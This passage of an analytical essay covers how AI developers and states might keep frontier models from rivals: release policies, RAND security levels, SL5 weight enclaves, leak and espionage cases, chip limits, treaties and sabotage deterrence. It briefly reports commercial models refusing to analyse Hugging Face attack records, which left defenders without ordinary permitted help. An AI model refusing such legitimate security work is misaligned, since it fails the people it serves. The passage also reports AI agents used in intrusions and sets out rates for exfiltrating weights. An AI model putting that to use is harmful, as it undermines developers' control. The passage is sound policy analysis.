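| Attackers find substitutes faster | λ = 0.95, *q* = 1 | λ = 0.70, *q* = 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find them faster | λ = 0.2, *q* = 1 | λ = 1.5, *q* = 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers are faster, but the model helps them more | λ = 2, *q* = 5 | λ = 0.5, *q* = 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

If the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, withholding it holds defenders back more whenever attackers find substitutes faster. A state with good spies may well find them faster than a hospital with none. This doesn't mean the developer should publish the model, because opportunists, who have almost no other way to get it, would gain nearly its full value, and nobody can recall published weights.

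Commey also considers giving selected defenders a head start, as Glasswing does, and then publishing. This works only if the defenders are protected before attackers find a substitute. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities, because the share for permanent control ranged from 7.7% to 32.3% depending on how widely the assumptions could vary, and nobody has measured most of the numbers that matter. The formulas also assume that the two groups find substitutes independently, but a new Chinese open-weight model becomes available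 to both on the same day.

None of Commey's four policies burdens defenders as much as the June order did at first. For two weeks, even the Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos, while an attacker with a substitute could keep working.

Defenders had a similar problem in July, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack with commercial AI models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines.

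## What keeping an AI system from rivals would require

The June order limited who could use Anthropic's models. A rival could still steal the weights, learn the research ideas behind them or build a similar model from scratch. Better security helps most against the theft of weights, less against the loss of ideas, and not at all against a rival that builds its own model.

### Guarding the weights

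Most plans for protecting weights use a scale that the American research organisation RAND (2024) set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts. RAND concentrated on the weights because a rival that steals them does not have to train the model, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are also easier to guard than the model's design, which an engineer can remember and many employees need to know, because a leading model's weights take up terabytes and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file.

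RAND listed 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before it arrives. It then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | What the attacker has, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
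| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A state that thought AI would decide the balance of power would presumably make stealing it a top priority, so a holder that wants to contain a model needs SL5. In March 2026 a non-profit group of security specialists, the SL5 Task Force, drafted a first version of what that would involve. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, cover the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Their main requirements are:

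- The network that holds the best models has no connection to any outside network.
- Within it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only code that the company has tested and signed can run there.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted disks.
- The rooms have no windows or wireless devices, and shielding stops radio signals from leaking out.
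- Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and two people must approve any operation on the weights.

The limit on outgoing data works because the file is so big. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabytes a second, a thief could copy them out in 100 seconds. At 100 kilobytes a second, he would need 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, which gives the company more time to notice. He could shrink the file first, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites research on compressing weights for this purpose. A file a tenth of the size would take about 12 days.

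A limit that low is difficult for a company with customers. A token is about four bytes, so a data centre that generates a million tokens a second for users sends out 4 megabytes a second. A limit high enough to allow this traffic would also allow a terabyte out in about three days.

Thiergart and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they consider a company whose AI systems do nearly all of its research, and which earns more from using its best model internally than from selling it. RAND had assumed in 2024 that customers would need the model online. For a company that still depends on those customers, the cost of SL5 includes the revenue lost by not selling its best model.

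Research would also become slower. Nobody could try out code directly in an enclave, and a company that trains one model across several distant sites might have to send disks between them every day. Some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the computer around them for protection, and their makers' security plans leave out physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also aren't sure that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

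### What has leaked so far

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights publicly online. Within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and Meta had no way to get the weights back. RAND treats this as the one clear case in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. It also mentions an arguable second case from January 2024, when the French company Mistral confirmed that someone at one of its customers had leaked a model.

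Nobody had to break in to leak Meta's and Mistral's models, because both companies had already given the weights to outsiders. By December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model whose developer kept the weights to itself. This is only mildly reassuring. A spy agency would keep such a theft quiet, and the developer might not know about it, just as Groves's security force caught none of the spies at Los Alamos.

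Developers don't claim to be close to SL5. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had started to limit outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights. It designed its protections at the time to stop most criminals, but not a government that specifically targeted the company. NIST, which sets American technical standards, held a workshop in July 2026 where a RAND researcher presented a standard for SL3, two levels below SL5 (NIST, 2026). NIST has also drafted security guidance for AI data centres. The law firm Wiley Rein reports in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the guidance is voluntary and leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to a later project.

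### Guarding the research ideas

A rival without the weights can still benefit from knowing how the leader trained its model. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), deals with techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing a language model needed for a given level of performance. At that rate, a developer whose ideas are a year out of date needs about three times as much computing for the same result, so stealing a year's worth of ideas would help it roughly as much as tripling its supply of chips.

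Stolen weights give a rival one model, which will be out of date within a year or so, while stolen ideas also help it build its next model. That makes the ideas especially valuable to Chinese developers, who have capable engineers but too few chips.

Ideas are also much harder to protect. A useful idea may fit into one sentence, so limiting outgoing data does not keep it in. Ideas are in code, documents and chat messages, and in the heads of researchers who go to conferences and change jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to get at them. The experts they consulted thought that every class of attacker could easily exploit human weaknesses, such as employees who say too much at a party.

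Their main remedy is to divide the work so that few people know everything, as Groves did. The lower levels mostly require good ordinary practice, while the top two require shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. They expect this to hurt productivity more than guarding the weights does, because the restrictions affect everyone's daily work. A company might therefore reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at only level 2.

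OpenAI has found even basic separation between projects difficult. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that the company kept most of its code in one shared store, so anyone with access could read the details of projects they didn't work on. The store's size and complexity may once have protected it, but AI agents can now search that much code. In July 2026 three researchers from a security company used one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the store. OpenAI says it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

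Former employees blame competition. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". It is difficult for any one company to fix this, because strict security slows it down immediately while its competitors carry on as before.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over a hidden microphone. *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff had found it in a conference room where executives discuss confidential research. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI thinks it had been there for about two days, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). Alfozan, who is presumed innocent, had joined the company in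 July 2025. The Indian Express reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to hire him for a new AI company.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best publicly documented theft of AI secrets happened at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined the company in 2019 and worked on its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to his personal account on Google's cloud service, and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors said he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and uploaded it as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

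NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the files Ding took covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. At the trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

Soon after Ding started copying, he was discussing a senior job at a Chinese start-up. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's badge at Google so that he would seem to be at the office.

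In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, which was still above the standard range of zero to six months.

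Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Nobody has shown that Zhisuan built anything like Google's system, and a start-up would have struggled to get the chips. But Ding had the files for more than a year and a half before he left Google, and a better-equipped buyer could have used them in that time. Ding's sentence is also unlikely to deter other thieves much. Peter Williams got more than seven years for selling eight hacking tools.

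### Limiting what rivals can build

Even perfect secrecy wouldn't stop a rival's researchers from having the same ideas, as GCHQ found when outside researchers independently invented the public-key encryption it had kept secret. To keep an AI system from a rival, a holder has to limit what the rival can do with those ideas.

The obvious way to keep an AI system from rivals is to limit their computing. Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Controls on chips therefore hold back training much more than use. But Barnett also cites estimates that, as researchers find better methods, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At those rates, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need between about 1,700 and 33,000 of the same chips a year from now, for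 a training run of the same length.

| Years from now | Chips needed, threefold a year | Chips needed, sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 4 | 1,200 | Less than one |

The United States limits the computing that Chinese companies can rent abroad to about 750 H100 chips. That many chips could train today's leading model in about four and a half years on the lower estimate, or little more than one year on the higher.

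How much this matters depends on the holder's aim. A holder who only wants to stay ahead benefits from the same efficiency gains as its rivals and still has more chips. But a holder who wants to stop rivals from ever building, say, a model that can design biological weapons can only delay them.

Chips are also spreading through smuggling and ordinary sales. Barnett doubts that governments could recover them once many small owners have them. He wants chips to work only if their location can be verified, and small customers to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips. New methods for training one model across many small sites could still evade a limit on the size of each site.

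### Agreements between states

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. He isn't trying to keep AI in American hands. He wants governments to be able to stop everyone, including themselves, from training dangerous models. His plan builds on an earlier proposal for an international agreement and works roughly like this:

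1. States ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing.
2. They move all but small groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
3. They track new chips from the factory, which is feasible while only a few factories make them.
4. They restrict research that would make training much cheaper or let people train a model across many small sites.
5. Each state checks that the others are complying.

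The biggest obstacle is the last step, in which a government would have to let its rivals check military data centres and secret research programmes, or persuade them in some other way that nothing was hidden there. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He admits that leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI now. If inspectors couldn't trust the monitoring equipment, states might have to switch the chips off, which would also end the legitimate use of existing models.

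The agreement would also have to come before anyone trains a model too dangerous to keep. A government could promise to delete such a model, but it couldn't prove that it had. A copy fits on a small disk, and training produces many copies because developers spread the model across many chips and save versions as they go. Even perfect records of the training run might not prove that every copy was gone, since the developer controls the hardware and could extract another. Nuclear inspectors can at least weigh plutonium and compare the total with what a reactor should have produced.

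Such an agreement also conflicts with strict secrecy. SL5 calls for sealed, shielded buildings that hardly anyone may enter, and a rival state can't easily tell what is happening inside. Before letting foreign inspectors in, a state would want a way for them to check how the chips were being used without seeing the weights or the research. Barnett says the existing tools are prototypes and would have to withstand attacks by states.

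### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think states could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argue that a state on the verge of AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it, first with secret cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those fail, with strikes on its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to seek dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

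The main objection to MAIM is that a state would have to attack first, on uncertain evidence. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that nobody could miss. Under MAIM, a government would have to judge when a rival's research was about to become decisive, and Barnett says nobody knows how to measure that, even for a model they can examine. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but one that acts on a guess may start a war over an ordinary training run. The threat of attack also gives every state a reason to hide or scatter its data centres.

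Sabotage doesn't always lead to war, though. The Stuxnet program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran didn't respond with open war. But Iran replaced the centrifuges fairly quickly. An AI developer with a spare copy of its weights would recover from a damaged training run even faster, unless the attack also destroyed its chips.

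### What to do with a short lead

People who expect AI to become decisive soon tend to want much stricter security. In 2023 Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, warned in a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. If he is right that a lead of months could settle the balance of power, losing a year's research to spies would be a disaster, and slower work might be worth accepting to prevent it.

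This approach could give a few people enormous power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to seize control of a country. Under SL5, outside researchers couldn't test the most capable model, and the public might not know it existed. Groves used secrecy partly to keep Congress from asking what the bomb cost.

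Developers could keep secrets from rivals and still give some outsiders access. Barnett recommends outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and government inspectors who work permanently at the companies. Each inspector could leak secrets, but a few well-vetted ones would add little to the risk from the company's own staff. The inspectors might still come to share the company's views, and they couldn't tell the public much.

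Others want more openness. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking governments not to ban open-weight models. They argued that such models increase transparency and help people find and fix security flaws, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Many signatories would profit from wider use of these models. Justin Cappos, a computer security professor quoted in the same article, replies that anyone who has the weights, whether a researcher or an attacker, can remove the safeguards.

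Helen Toner takes a position between these two. Her 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that dangerous abilities will eventually spread because they keep getting cheaper to reproduce. But a leading developer can see an ability coming some time before almost anyone can have it. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare, for example by helping software makers fix flaws or getting companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Project Glasswing is a small version of this.

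The buffer may last only a few months, judging by how closely open-weight models follow closed ones. That's enough time to write many software fixes but, as WannaCry showed, not to get everyone to install them. Better security for weights would help even if it only delayed a theft, because a theft could end the buffer early.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has no connection with the Google case, thinks governments worry too much about who develops a technology first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that in earlier industrial revolutions, countries gained most from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the whole economy. This took decades and depended on large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable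 parts in one industry after another. On this view, a government should spend more on training people to use AI and worry less about leaks.

His argument fits what happened after 1843, when most countries could buy British machines and still didn't industrialise. But it depends on AI spreading at about the speed of earlier technologies. If automated researchers speed up progress as much as Aschenbrenner expects, the race could be decided before wide adoption matters much. A government that is unsure could try to do both, but only up to a point, because a company can't spread its best model through the economy while keeping it in a building with no outside connection.
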